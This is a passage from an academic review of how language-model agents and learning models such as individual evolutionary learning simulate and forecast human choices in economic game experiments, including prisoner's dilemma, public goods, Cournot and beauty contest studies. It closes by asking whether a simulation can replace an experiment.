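Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, simulated a large prisoner's dilemma experiment in which each person chose one action per round and played it against all their neighbours in a network. Mutual cooperation paid 7 points, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and the other outcomes paid nothing. The network was either a lattice of 625 places with four neighbours each or a network of 604 places with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In further sessions, the neighbours changed at random every round.

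They first tried nine open models on the lattice and found very different levels of cooperation. For the rest of the study they used the model closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4. With this model, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and it was about the same on both networks. On the lattice, the simulated and human cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.61 across rounds, but the changes in those rates had a correlation of only 0.28.

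The table gives average cooperation and its spread, the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates.

| Network | People, average | Agents, average | People, spread | Agents, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
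| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The averages are off by 4 to 9 points, which is fairly good. But the first row compares the model with the data that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used to select it, so it is not a forecast. The other three rows are a better test, and in them the model got the direction of one design effect wrong. On the uneven network, people cooperated less when their neighbours kept changing, while the agents cooperated more.

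On the lattice, the agents' cooperation rates had a spread of 0.069, about 40% of the human spread. If the game lasted 50 rounds, identical agents cooperating at random 29% of the time would have a spread of 0.064 by chance alone, so 0.069 would indicate almost no variety among the agents. On the uneven network, the agents differed nearly as much as people did, probably because they had different numbers of neighbours and so met different situations. People's spread was similar on both networks, as one would expect if many of their differences existed before the game.

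The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. For agents in the same position on the lattice, the estimated probabilities of cooperating typically differed from people's by 40 percentage points. After a defection, the difference was 24 points, and the agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people.

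Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the agents with players who tossed a coin every round. This reduced the 40-point error to about 26 points but did not bring the distribution of cooperation rates closer to the human one in every condition. Varying the temperature between agents, or telling some of them that they were students or giving them a gender, changed little. The missing variety therefore has to come from another source, most obviously data on how people differ.

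### Training the model on choices

Researchers have used human data to shape these agents in three ways. Some train the model further on recorded choices, which changes its weights. Others test several prompts and keep the mixture whose answers best match people's. Others write a profile of each participant from that person's record and include it in an agent's prompt.

Centaur is the largest example of further training, also called fine-tuning. Marcel Binz and colleagues released it in 2025 after training the open model Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants withheld from training better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices in experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or an entirely new topic, which is a much harder test than predicting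 the choices of new participants in familiar experiments.

These are mainly tests of next-move prediction, with the participant's real earlier choices in the prompt. In the simulations by Namazova and colleagues described earlier, Centaur had to react to its own choices and adapted to a change in rewards less well than its base model. Because fine-tuning optimizes only next-move prediction, it can produce the same weakness as the rule "repeat your last move".

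### Choosing prompts for their fit

Selecting prompts leaves the network unchanged and needs far less data, but it risks overfitting. Manning and Horton imagine an experiment in which people divide $20 between themselves and a stranger, and most give away $6 to $9. A prompt to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 would reproduce the data perfectly but make no sense if there were only $5 to divide. A prompt that describes the agent as self-interested but fair might fit both games.

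They therefore wrote ten candidate prompts based on a theory, the level-k model of the previous section. One reads "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They had GPT-4o play the 11–20 game 100 times with each prompt and calculated which mixture of prompts best matched the choices of the 108 students. The quoted prompt received a weight of 47%, one covering levels 0 to 5 received 34%, and one describing a player who picks low numbers at random received 11%. The mixture reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human choices from 2.7 to 0.3. In two variants of the game not used to select the mixture, the divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

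As a control, they repeated the selection with ten prompts that each told the agent to always pick one particular number. The resulting mixture reproduced the original game exactly but did worse than unprompted GPT-4o on both variants. A set of historical figures failed even on the original game, and the selection gave 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar.

Manning and Horton then registered their forecasts in advance and ran new experiments. In four new games with 955 participants, the theory-based mixture had a divergence 53% to 73% lower than GPT-4o alone. In two of these games, it forecast the participants' choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's data on the corresponding games did. Manning and Horton report similar gains for allocation games, in which people divide money between themselves and others.

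For the largest test, they defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus, the rule for earning it and other features. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and collected choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 of them, about three people per game. The table shows how much more probability the agents typically assigned to people's actual choices than each rival did.

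| Rival forecast | Ratio in favour of the agents |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without added prompts | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Every number equally likely | 1.22 |

The agents' forecasts were the best, but the ones they were compared with were weak. The agents' smallest lead was over a forecast that every number is equally likely, so the other three forecasts did worse than that one. With 13 numbers to choose from, the equal-probability forecast gives each number a 7.7% chance, and a ratio of 1.22 raises this to about 9.4%. Manning and Horton added the cognitive hierarchy model after registering their plan, and set its average number of reasoning steps at 1.5, far above the values that Wright and Leyton-Brown had found to fit best. A lower value would probably have helped here, because it makes the model's choices more random.

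The agents' best guess still matched 24% of people's choices, against roughly 9% for a random guess. Because the games were sampled at random, the result applies, on average, to the whole family of games. But the family contains only one-shot games, in which an agent makes a single choice, so the test cannot detect errors that build up over rounds.

### Profiles from 3,691 participants

Na and colleagues tested language-model agents in complete public goods games with many rounds. The agents could also chat, reward and punish where the design allowed it. The study used both waves of Alsobay and colleagues' experiment.

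1. From the literature, they drew up a list of 30 features of behaviour, such as a person's usual contribution or willingness to punish. The model GPT-5-mini went through the records of 366 games from the first wave and wrote a profile of each of the 3,691 participants. It scored each feature from 0 to 10, but only where the record contained direct evidence, and it cited that evidence in the profile.
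2. They simulated 48 of these games with profiles drawn from the other 318, showing the agents one feature at a time. They kept the feature whose simulations came closest to the human results and added others as long as the match improved.
3. They simulated 250 games from the second wave, which covered 40 new designs and new participants, without changing the selection.

They applied the same procedure to two other families of games. In the bargaining games, groups of three traded chips whose values differed from player to player. Profiles came from 144 people who had traded two or three types of chip, and the test used 48 games with four types of chip. The third family was money-request games from Manning and Horton's experiment, with 596 designs for building profiles and 884 for testing.

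For each design, Na and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human results, which is the average amount by which one would have to shift the simulated results to turn them into the human ones. They converted the average distance *D* into a score:

score = 100 × (*D*(reference) − *D*) / (*D*(reference) − *D*(human)).

*D*(human) is the expected distance between two human samples of the same size, so a score of 100 means that the simulation does about as well as repeating the experiment. The reference is an uninformed forecast, which for public goods gives every game an efficiency of 0.5, halfway between nobody contributing and everyone contributing everything. For these games, *D*(reference) was 0.258 and *D*(human) was 0.091. The best one-feature profile had a distance of 0.149, so its score was 100 × 0.110/0.168, or about 65.5.

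| Agents | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| One feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Two features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| All features with evidence | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

The personas came from three existing collections of descriptions of Americans, which cover demographics, interests and survey answers. They helped less than a single feature of how people had behaved in an earlier game of the same kind. In public goods games, the most helpful feature was how sharply a person cuts contributions after others free-ride or cause conflict. The models in SILICA lacked something close to this, since they kept contributing where people gave up.

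The gain of 66.5 points over agents without a profile is large and clearly significant. A score of 65.5 is harder to judge, because the reference ignores the design completely. Even a constant prediction equal to the average efficiency of the first-wave games would be better informed. Na and colleagues included no such constant, no regression on the design's features and no agents with a fitted rule. Alsobay and colleagues' elastic net forecast average efficiency in the same 20 settings, but it used the results without punishment as an input, so the two errors are not directly comparable.

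### Why one feature was enough

Adding features never improved the score in the new designs. In bargaining, the full profile scored significantly worse than one feature, and in the other two families the differences could be due to chance. Na and colleagues suggest that extra features may be redundant or give the model conflicting guidance, and that longer descriptions can make agents more alike. Their comparisons cannot distinguish between these explanations.

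The public goods data support the idea that the features are redundant. In the new games, the six best single features each reduced the typical error in efficiency by 5.8 to 6.7 points. All six concern how a person contributes, such as how much they usually give or how closely they follow others. Each feature comes with its evidence, which can include the person's actual contributions. A profile that lists contributions of 20, 20, 18 and then 4 after two others gave nothing provides the model with much more information than a score of 8 out of 10. One feature may therefore contain most of the information that the others add.

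Some features increased the error, and a profile of how readily someone makes promises raised it by 5.6 points. In public goods, the ranking of the features was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the first wave and the new designs. Data from old designs can therefore help a researcher choose what to put into the prompt for a new one, at least within a family of games and with the same language model. When Na and colleagues changed the models that wrote the profiles or played the games, the procedure selected different features. With GPT-5.1 as the player, agents without a profile already scored 91.6 in bargaining, but only −9.3 in public goods.

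Profiles transferred unevenly between families of games. Agents with profiles from public goods or bargaining games made better money requests than agents with none, but profiles from money requests lowered the public goods score from −1.0 to −68.0. Profiles from the other two families did not clearly help in bargaining. A single money request probably gives too little information about how a person would treat a group over many rounds, while a record of many rounds gives some information about how they respond to incentives.

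The money-request result also has a weakness for forecasting designs, because Na and colleagues pooled all designs with the same type of bonus rule before comparing requests. Agents can then score well if they produce the right mix of high and low requests, even if the high ones come in the wrong designs. When Na and colleagues compared each simulated request with people's choices in the same design, agents without a profile did better, with an average distance of 0.27 of the permitted range, compared with 0.32 for the one-feature profile. Part of this reversal may come from the measure, which compares one simulated request at a time and so favours agents who always pick a number near the middle. Even so, the reversal leaves no good evidence that profiles improve forecasts of how people respond to a particular change in the payoffs of these games. The public goods scores don't have this problem,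 because Na and colleagues compared each of the 40 designs separately.

### Experiments the model may have read about

Researchers know which designs they held out when they fit a decision rule, but a language model's training text may include the results of a design that is missing from the profiles and prompts. If the model then matches the human data, it may be reproducing a published result. General knowledge of how people behave in experiments is useful for forecasting, but reproducing a published result is no evidence that the model can forecast a design nobody has run.

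The easiest way to keep a model from recognising the game is to disguise it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two actions "green" and "brown" in the prompts to avoid the usual vocabulary. This may not be enough, because the payoffs and the network stay the same. Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment is not a reliable check either, because in SILICA a model's ability to name the experiment did not predict how it behaved.

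Changing the payoffs is more informative, because the published result is then no longer the profitable one. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* includes a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection. In the altered version the responder gets 40, and so does better by rejecting any offer below 40. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason before answering used that threshold. Another rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was about a third of the total, as is known for responders in the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma altered so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff, this second model cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds.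 There are no human data for the altered games, so Bin Tareaf compared the models' choices with the payoffs. The test can therefore detect a memorised habit, but not whether the agents behave like people.

Manning and Horton relied on the large number of possible games to limit the chance that GPT-4o had been trained on the results. They had only just defined the 883,320 games, so its training text is very unlikely to include results for many of them. If it did include results for a few, a random sample would contain those games only in proportion to their share of the total.

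Na and colleagues relied on dates to ensure that their main models had not learned the results of the three experiments. The models' knowledge ended in May and September 2024, and the experiments first appeared online in August and September 2025. The models could still have learned from older public goods experiments. Newer models may have learned from text that includes the results of Alsobay and colleagues' second wave, so a researcher who repeats the test with a stronger model can't be sure that the 40 designs are new to it. That test would need designs whose results have not been published.

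## Forecasts made before the experiment was run

A language model may have been trained on text about the experiment it is supposed to forecast, and a researcher who builds a model by hand may have read about the experiment too. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder chose the form of their model after studying all the sessions. Such knowledge can make a forecast look better than it is, by an unknown amount. Anufriev, Arifovic and colleagues (2022) report in *The role of information in a continuous double auction* that a learning model, modified for that type of auction, fitted their market experiment reasonably well. Agents need some changes before they can trade at all, but a reader cannot tell which changes the auction's rules required and which were made because of the results.

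If researchers forecast an experiment before running it, they can't have adjusted the model to fit the results. They also aren't limited to designs that other people have already run, which tend to be similar, and can pick a game in which the model looks likely to fail.

The protection depends on recording the forecast. A team that forecasts in private can still run five designs and report only the two that worked, or choose the measure of success after seeing the data. Registering the forecast in advance, as Manning and Horton did with their language-model agents, makes both harder.

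### A pool of candidate actions

Several forecasts of this kind use individual evolutionary learning (IEL), which Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard developed for games with very many possible actions. EWA keeps a score for every action, which is impractical if a player can name any number between 0 and 100. An IEL agent keeps only a pool of candidate actions, usually 100 or 200, which it draws at random before the game.

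1. *Experimentation.* With a small probability, usually 3.3% per candidate, it replaces a candidate with a new random one.
2. *Replication.* It works out the forgone payoff of every candidate, meaning what that action would have earned in the last round given what the others did. To fill each place in the new pool, it draws two candidates at random and copies the better one.
3. *Choice.* It picks one candidate from the new pool at random, giving candidates with higher forgone payoffs a higher probability.

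Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko (2024), in *Individual evolutionary learning in repeated beauty contest games*, simulated a game in which 15 agents each name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to half the average wins. In one run the first guesses averaged 35.7, so the target was 17.9. Suppose an agent in that game has a pool of only five candidates (12, 20, 35, 60 and 90), guessed 60, and replaces 90 with 25 in the experimentation step. In this version, a candidate's forgone payoff is 1/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is its distance from the target.

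| Candidate | Forgone payoff | Chance of filling each place in the new pool | Copies in a typical new pool | Chance of being the next guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.185 | 36% | 2 | 87.9% |
| 12 | 0.028 | 28% | 1 | 6.6% |
| 25 | 0.019 | 20% | 1 | 4.6% |
| 35 | 0.003 | 12% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 60 | 0.001 | 4% | 0 | 0% |

After one round, an agent that had guessed 60 will most likely guess 20. It does not reason about what the others will do next. It remembers past rounds only through the number of copies of each action in its pool. An action that would have done well in several rounds has many copies, so it can survive a round in which it would have done badly. Pools soon fill with near-identical candidates, so the exact formula for the last step hardly matters.

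In *Individual evolutionary learning with many agents*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2012) recall an early success in simulating a tax scheme for paying for a public good. One parameter sets how heavily the scheme taxes a player whose request differs from the average of the others' requests. Standard theories of learning imply that play settles down if the parameter is above some critical value and not below it. The simulated agents settled down at every value tried, fastest at around 50 and more slowly on either side. They report that experiments with groups of five people confirmed this. They then simulated larger groups and found that the time to settle depends only on the parameter divided by the number of players, so 100 agents with the parameter at 1,000 take as long as five agents with it at 50. They had no human data for groups of that size.

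### Three firms, then two and four

In *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot*, Arifovic, Diao and Hanaki (2025) fitted IEL to one experiment, forecast the results of new designs, and then ran those designs. In a Cournot game, each player is a firm that decides how much to produce. All firms sell at the same price, which falls as total output rises. In this version, the price is 45 − √(3*Q*), where *Q* is total output, and producing *q* units costs *q*^1.5. For three firms, the formulas give these benchmarks.

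| | Output per firm | Total output | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion (highest joint profit) | 56 | 169 | 22.5 | 844 |
| Nash equilibrium | 81 | 243 | 18 | 729 |
| Competition (price equals the cost of one more unit) | 100 | 300 | 15 | 500 |

Where play ends up may depend on what players can see. Suppose two firms produce 81 each and the third raises its output to 100. The price falls to about 17. The third firm now earns 696, which is less than the 729 it earned before but more than the 645 that each of its rivals earns. Players who see everyone's profits and copy the most successful firm will therefore drift towards competition. Players who see only the price and total output can at best work out their own best reply, which leads to the Nash equilibrium.

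The agents in the model care about more than their own profit. Their payoff is

own profit + β × (average profit) − γ × (shortfall below the average, if any),

and β and γ differ between agents. Individualistic agents have zero for both, cooperative agents have a positive β, retaliatory agents have a positive γ, and flexible agents adjust their values according to how the others' profits compare with their own.

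The data for the fit came from an experiment that Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans published in 2002, in which groups of three played 100 rounds. Arifovic and colleagues searched for the parameters that brought the distribution of simulated group outputs closest to the real one. They did not fit individual choices. They assumed that all agents were individualistic in groups that saw only the price and total output, because players in those groups could not work out each other's profits. For groups that also saw each member's output and profit, the best fit was 20% cooperative, 40% retaliatory and 40% flexible agents, with no individualistic ones.

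The fit uses a different population of agents for each kind of feedback. With three players, the model reproduces the effect of feedback because that effect was in the data, as Arifovic and colleagues acknowledge, so it could not forecast the effect of another kind of feedback without new data. The real forecasts are for groups of two and four players, just outside the tested range.

Arifovic and colleagues simulated each condition 50 times for 100 rounds and drew two hypotheses from the results. The first was that full feedback would make competitive outcomes more frequent, and collusive outcomes too in groups of two or three. The second was that larger groups would collude less, but only under full feedback. The researchers then recruited 117 people at Simon Fraser University between September 2019 and January 2020 and formed 40 groups, six to nine per condition. They counted a round as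 collusive if total output was below the midpoint between the collusive and Nash levels, and as competitive if it was above the midpoint between the Nash and competitive levels. With three players, these midpoints are about 206 and 272 units.

The table gives the results for the first hypothesis. Each *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if feedback had no effect.

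| Forecast for full feedback | Two players | Three players | Four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competitive outcomes | Not confirmed (*p* = 0.81) | Confirmed (*p* = 0.01) | Confirmed (*p* = 0.02) |
| More collusive outcomes | Not confirmed (*p* = 0.23) | Not confirmed (*p* = 0.94) | No forecast (*p* = 0.56) |

Two of the three forecasts about feedback in groups of a new size were wrong, and only the one for four players came true. The model's forecast of collusion among three players, the group size it was fitted to, was also wrong. This may be because participants in the new experiment, unlike those in the old one, had an on-screen profit calculator, which they used about three times per round. With so few groups, though, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

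The evidence on group size is harder to interpret. Arifovic and colleagues measured collusion by the price, on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the price with the highest joint profit. In their regression, each additional player lowers this measure by 0.67 under aggregate feedback and by 0.35 under full feedback. The effect was therefore larger under aggregate feedback, where the model had forecast none. But the share of collusive rounds did not differ significantly between group sizes under either kind of feedback (*p* = 0.40 and 0.71). The regression also has a separate constant for each group. Because a group's size and feedback never change, these constants can absorb the whole effect of both, and the estimates then depend on which groups serve as the baseline. Arifovic and colleagues call the forecast partly confirmed, but this analysis of forty groups can hardly confirm or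 refute it.

They suggest that reasoning ability may explain why three players colluded more than two under full feedback, the opposite of the model's forecast. The three-player groups with full feedback scored much higher than the others on a reasoning test. Across all groups, each additional point in a group's average score was associated with 1.6 fewer units of output per person, significant only at the 10% level. The explanation is plausible, but they found it after seeing the results. To test it, a researcher could form groups by test score and forecast which ones will collude.

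Forecasts of direction are easy to mark right or wrong, but they give little information about accuracy. If Arifovic and colleagues had reported the gap between the simulated and real shares of competitive rounds in each condition, readers could compare those errors with the 12 or 13 points typical for the prisoner's dilemma. They also published the forecasts and the results together, first in a 2023 discussion paper, so readers have to trust that the forecasts came first.

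### Guessing games that nobody had repeated

Anufriev and colleagues applied IEL to nine versions of the guessing game (or beauty contest) from three earlier studies. They kept the pool size and experimentation rate at their standard values instead of fitting them. In the first test, they gave the agents the real guesses from the first round and simulated the later rounds. The table gives the typical error in the median guess, on a scale from 0 to 100.

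| Rule | Players name one number | Players name two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| IEL | 7.44 | 5.16 |
| Guess the last target | 7.56 | 19.70 |
| Move part of the way from the last guess to the last target | 10.79 | 8.02 |

In the one-number games, IEL is no better than a rule that can be stated in four words. Anufriev and colleagues write that IEL had the lowest error in most of these games and in all the two-number games, but by their figures it did so in two of the six one-number games and three of the four two-number games. The result is still to IEL's credit, because IEL needed no fitting, while they estimated the third rule's parameter from the same sessions it was simulating.

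A modeller using standard parameters must also choose how the agents score guesses. In the one-number games only the closest guess wins, but the agents used the smoother payoff from the worked example, which rewards any guess near the target. When Anufriev and colleagues gave them the true all-or-nothing payoff, the error rose from 7.44 to 20.31. Often no candidate in the pool would have won, so all scored zero and the agent picked one at random. There is a good argument for the smoother payoff, since a guess near the target is more likely to win. But someone forecasting a game without data would have to choose between the two payoffs without knowing that the choice can nearly triple the error.

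In a second test, the agents received no human data and made their first guesses at random. They still ended up where people had in each version, and the versions settled in the same order, from fastest to slowest.

Anufriev and colleagues then simulated two games that, as far as they knew, nobody had played repeatedly. Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger had people play each for a single round. In one game, the target is ⅔ × (average + 30), so a higher average raises the target. In the other, it is 100 − ⅔ × average, so a higher average lowers the target (negative feedback). The equilibrium is 60 in both. In 1,000 simulations with eight agents, both games reached 60. The negative-feedback game got there faster and overshot on the way, while the other rose gradually from below.

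Inertia explains the difference. Suppose everyone guesses 50 and then moves 70% of the way to the target. With positive feedback, the target is 53.3 and the next guess is 52.3. With negative feedback, the target is 66.7 and the next guess is 61.7, already close to 60. Anufriev and colleagues also replaced the factor ⅔ with 20/21 and with ⅓. At 20/21, the positive-feedback game had not settled after 15 rounds. At ⅓, both games settled quickly and the difference seemed to disappear.

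No one appears to have published a direct test of these forecasts since, but their general direction was not new. *Why do we guess better in negative feedback situations?* (Sutan and Willinger, 2005) had already reported that the final winning numbers in a negative-feedback game with several rounds came very close to the equilibrium. *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Sutan and Willinger, 2016) describes earlier findings that play strays further from equilibrium when players gain by moving in the same direction as the others than when they gain by moving the opposite way. *An Experiment on a Multi-Period Beauty Contest Game* (Hanaki and Takahashi, 2023) found the same pattern in a different game, where people forecast prices for several future periods.

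A new experiment would therefore be most useful for testing the claim that the difference shrinks as the factor falls. It would need only six designs (two kinds of feedback at each of three factors), and the simulated paths are already published.

### Rules designed on simulated players

Simulated players can also help to find a design. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used them to search for a rule that divides a public fund in a way people would vote for. In their game, one player receives 10 coins per round and three others receive between 2 and 10 each. Everyone decides how much to put into the fund, which grows by 60% before the rule divides it. A group plays ten rounds under each of two rules and votes on which to play again.

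Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people's contributions, using pilot games with more than 4,000 participants. They added a simple model of voting, in which players favour the rule that paid them more relative to their endowment. They then trained a second network over some ten million simulated games with the imitators, adjusting its sharing rule to win more votes.

Koster and colleagues also had 100 hand-made rules compete for the simulated votes. The winning rule paid players according to the share of their endowment they had contributed. The simulations led them to expect a close contest between this rule and their own, so they recruited more people for that comparison. It was the closest of their three comparisons with hand-made rules.

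| Rival of the learned rule | Real votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back what he or she put in, plus growth | 60.8% |
| Payment by share of endowment contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule learned on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| People trained for an hour to divide the fund | 63.3% |

The fourth row gives the most direct evidence on whether fitting agents to human choices is worthwhile. Koster and colleagues trained that rule in the same way, except that the simulated players adjusted their contributions to maximize their own earnings instead of imitating people. The resulting rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. When all four players had equal endowments, the two rules were about equally popular, so the human data mattered only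 in unequal groups.

A search of this kind is a hard test of a simulation because it favours rules under which the simulated players behave well, including any under which they behave better than people would. A rule found by search is therefore more likely than a randomly chosen one to depend on a mistake in the simulated players, so its success with real groups is better evidence that the simulation is accurate.

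### Fit, simulate, rerun, refit

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) later went through this cycle more than once in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. In their game, four players share a pool of at most 200 units. Each round, a rule allocates units to the players, who keep some and return the rest, and the returned units grow by 40%. The game ends if the pool runs out.

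Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the next move in 537 games, mostly played under hand-made rules that ranged from equal shares to shares in proportion to what each player had returned in the last round. From the many versions saved during training, they kept four that, in simulations of whole games, produced high earnings under the hand-made rules and low earnings under a random rule. This guards against choosing a network that predicts single moves well but simulates whole games badly.

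The researchers trained an allocation rule to maximize the simulated players' total earnings. It learned to cut off players who returned nothing, but only for one to five rounds, and to share more equally when the pool was full.

Koster and colleagues then tested each rule with 40 groups of real people. The learned rule produced about 150% more earnings than the best of three hand-made rules and divided them more equally. The spread of outcomes in the simulated games closely resembled that in the real ones, although the researchers judged this from graphs and did not report a forecast error.

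Koster and colleagues then ran a better test of the simulated players, using a simple rule they wrote to imitate the learned one. The rule divides a fraction (*R*/200)^22 of the pool equally, where *R* is the pool's size, and the rest in proportion to what players returned. The equal shares take up almost none of the pool at 100 units, 10% at 180 units and 57% at 195 units. They chose the exponent 22 in simulations, and the simulated players had seen no games with such a rule. They forecast that it would do about as well as the learned rule, and in a new experiment real groups earned amounts that did not differ significantly between the two. Both rules beat the proportional one. The forecast held up even though the participants had also read an explanation of the simple rule, which the simulated players could not do.

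Koster and colleagues added the new games to the old ones, 990 in all, trained new simulated players on them, and used these players to learn a second rule. In a test with 80 groups per rule, groups under the second rule earned more than groups under the simple rule, but the earnings were divided less equally, roughly as the simulations had forecast. Refitting helps because the search for a rule leads to conditions that the original data did not cover, and the new experiment supplies data from them.

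The simulations did not predict that participants would clearly prefer the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand, even though the refitted one earned them more. The imitators in the second study predicted how much people would return to the pool, but not their opinions of the rule. Simulations forecast that games under the first learned rule would last 271 rounds on average, compared with 105 under the proportional rule. The real games stopped after 40 rounds, so that forecast remains untested.

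Data used to refit a model can no longer test it, so each refit needs a new experimental design. *The Agentic Perspective in Experimental Economics* (2025), an opinion article, recommends a similar workflow but ends it by having the fitted agents replay the original experiment. If the results are close enough, the human version of the game counts as solved. A replay can reveal a bad model, but the agents have already been fitted to those results. Researchers can test whether refitting helps by comparing the old and refitted agents' errors in forecasting the same new experiment. The Cournot study makes this easy, since they could refit the model to its 40 groups and then use both versions to forecast how groups of five will play.

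## Whether a simulation can replace an experiment

If fitted agents keep predicting the results of new experiments well, a researcher may wonder whether to run the next one. The argument for skipping it has five premises.

1. The decision rule captures what drives people's choices.
2. The rule stays the same when the design changes.
3. The new design lies within what the data cover.
4. The people who would have taken part resemble those whose choices the researcher used.
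5. The forecast's error is smaller than that of the experiment the researcher could afford.

### What the rule leaves out

Several rules may fit the choices from one design but predict different choices in the next, as with the two accounts of declining contributions in public goods games. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a rule describes the cause of people's behaviour.

A forecaster can argue that an approximation is enough. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) describe a dispute over this point in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*. In 1987, Barry O'Neill reported an experiment in which people seemed to play close to equilibrium. Brown and Rosenthal reanalysed his data and rejected the equilibrium on statistical grounds, and O'Neill replied that a theory can be inexact and still be close. With enough data, a statistician can reject any model that is not exactly right,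 so a rejection is a poor guide to how useful the model is. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder take a similar view of their own agents, which choose at random after a round in which only one player cooperated. The researchers do not suppose that people consciously randomize, and suggest that participants may be unsure what to do.

Very simple rules can approximate human learning. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, point to research in which models without foresight predicted how people learn in some multi-agent settings. They also discuss the observation that social interaction tends to complicate learning. Trust is one such complication. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* compares a model's advance predictions with people's choices in 16 conditions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the game of Chicken,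 in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players. The model needed a trust mechanism to explain behaviour across the conditions, even though the participants' opponents were computer agents.

A rule based only on payoffs and the last round leaves out trust that people carry from one game to another. It may still forecast well when everyone plays a single game with strangers, because there is little trust to carry over. But the omission could matter a great deal if a new design has people play Chicken before the prisoner's dilemma. The rule can leave out some influences on choices, but it has to include any that the new design changes.

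### The Lucas critique

Even a rule with the right ingredients may change when the game does. Robert Lucas made this objection in 1976 to fellow economists who fitted equations to past data and used them to forecast the effects of new government policies. He pointed out that the equations reflect decisions people made under the old policies, and that people will decide differently under new ones. For example, unemployment tended to be low in the past when inflation was high, but a government that raises inflation on purpose to create jobs cannot rely on this, because people come to expect the inflation and adjust to it.

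Suppose a researcher fits a rule to public goods games with a marginal per capita return of 0.4, and finds that players put a weight of 0.3 on their neighbours' contributions. That weight may apply only when the return is 0.4. If the return rises to 0.8, people may respond differently, but the agents will keep the old weight.

The standard remedy is to find parameters that should not depend on the design, such as the speed of learning, and derive behaviour from them and the payoffs. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's agents, for example, change their opening moves when the payoffs change, although their six parameters stay fixed. Wunder and colleagues doubt that psychological plausibility offers much protection, arguing that a plausible model fails in the same way if the situation changes as its builder did not imagine, or if people depart from its assumptions in small but important ways.

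How much the parameters shift is an empirical question, and some of the evidence is reassuring. Erev and colleagues used a learning rule to forecast play in two-player games, once with parameters fitted to similar games and once with parameters from earlier research on individuals who chose among several options with no opponent. The mean squared error was 0.0274 with the first set of parameters and only slightly higher, 0.0281, with the second, compared with 0.0572 for Nash equilibrium.

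Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder conjecture that some parts of a rule may stay constant because learning takes effort and people adjust only where the gain is large enough. They calculated what a player could earn against a population of their agents. The best rule that never adjusts earned 43.6 per session in rescaled payoffs. Adjusting only the opening move of each supergame raised this to 54.3, and adjusting the later moves as well raised it only to 55.4. If they are right, a design that makes adjustment in later rounds more profitable could change the part of the rule that has been constant so far, making the simulation less accurate.

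The critique is strongest when researchers want to apply laboratory findings to policy. Nay and Vorobeychik hope that simulations will eventually help design development programmes, for instance to get rural communities to maintain shared water systems. Villagers know one another, can talk, and will keep meeting for decades, so their decision rules could differ from those of anonymous students in many ways at once.

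### Designs and people outside the data

The case for using agents is strongest when a new design is familiar in some respects and new in others, as it was for unseen ranges of Delta-RD. A simple regression may forecast a design similar to earlier ones nearly as well as agents do, and nobody has checked the agents on very different designs. Most new designs fall between these extremes, so agents can still be useful even if the new design must lie within the data.

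Erev and Roth examined all the published experiments with at least 100 rounds of games that have a single equilibrium, in which players randomize. Equilibrium forecasts were much worse for some experimenters' games than for others'. Since nobody had chosen the games at random, the results could not show how accurate any model is on average. Erev and colleagues later proposed defining a class of games and testing the models on a random sample from it, so that the average error applies to the rest of the class.

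This guarantee holds on average across the class, not for every game in it, and it covers only the games included in the class's definition. For example, a researcher who defines a class by its payoffs and length can learn nothing from the sample about the effect of adding chat.

A simulation fitted to students' choices tells a researcher mostly about students, but so does an experiment with students, so the simulation is no worse in this respect than the experiment it would replace. Participant pools may also differ less than one might fear. Erev and colleagues ran their test games in Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh, and concluded from the similar results that their findings did not depend closely on the pool. Wunder and colleagues suggest simulating a different mix of player types on the same network.

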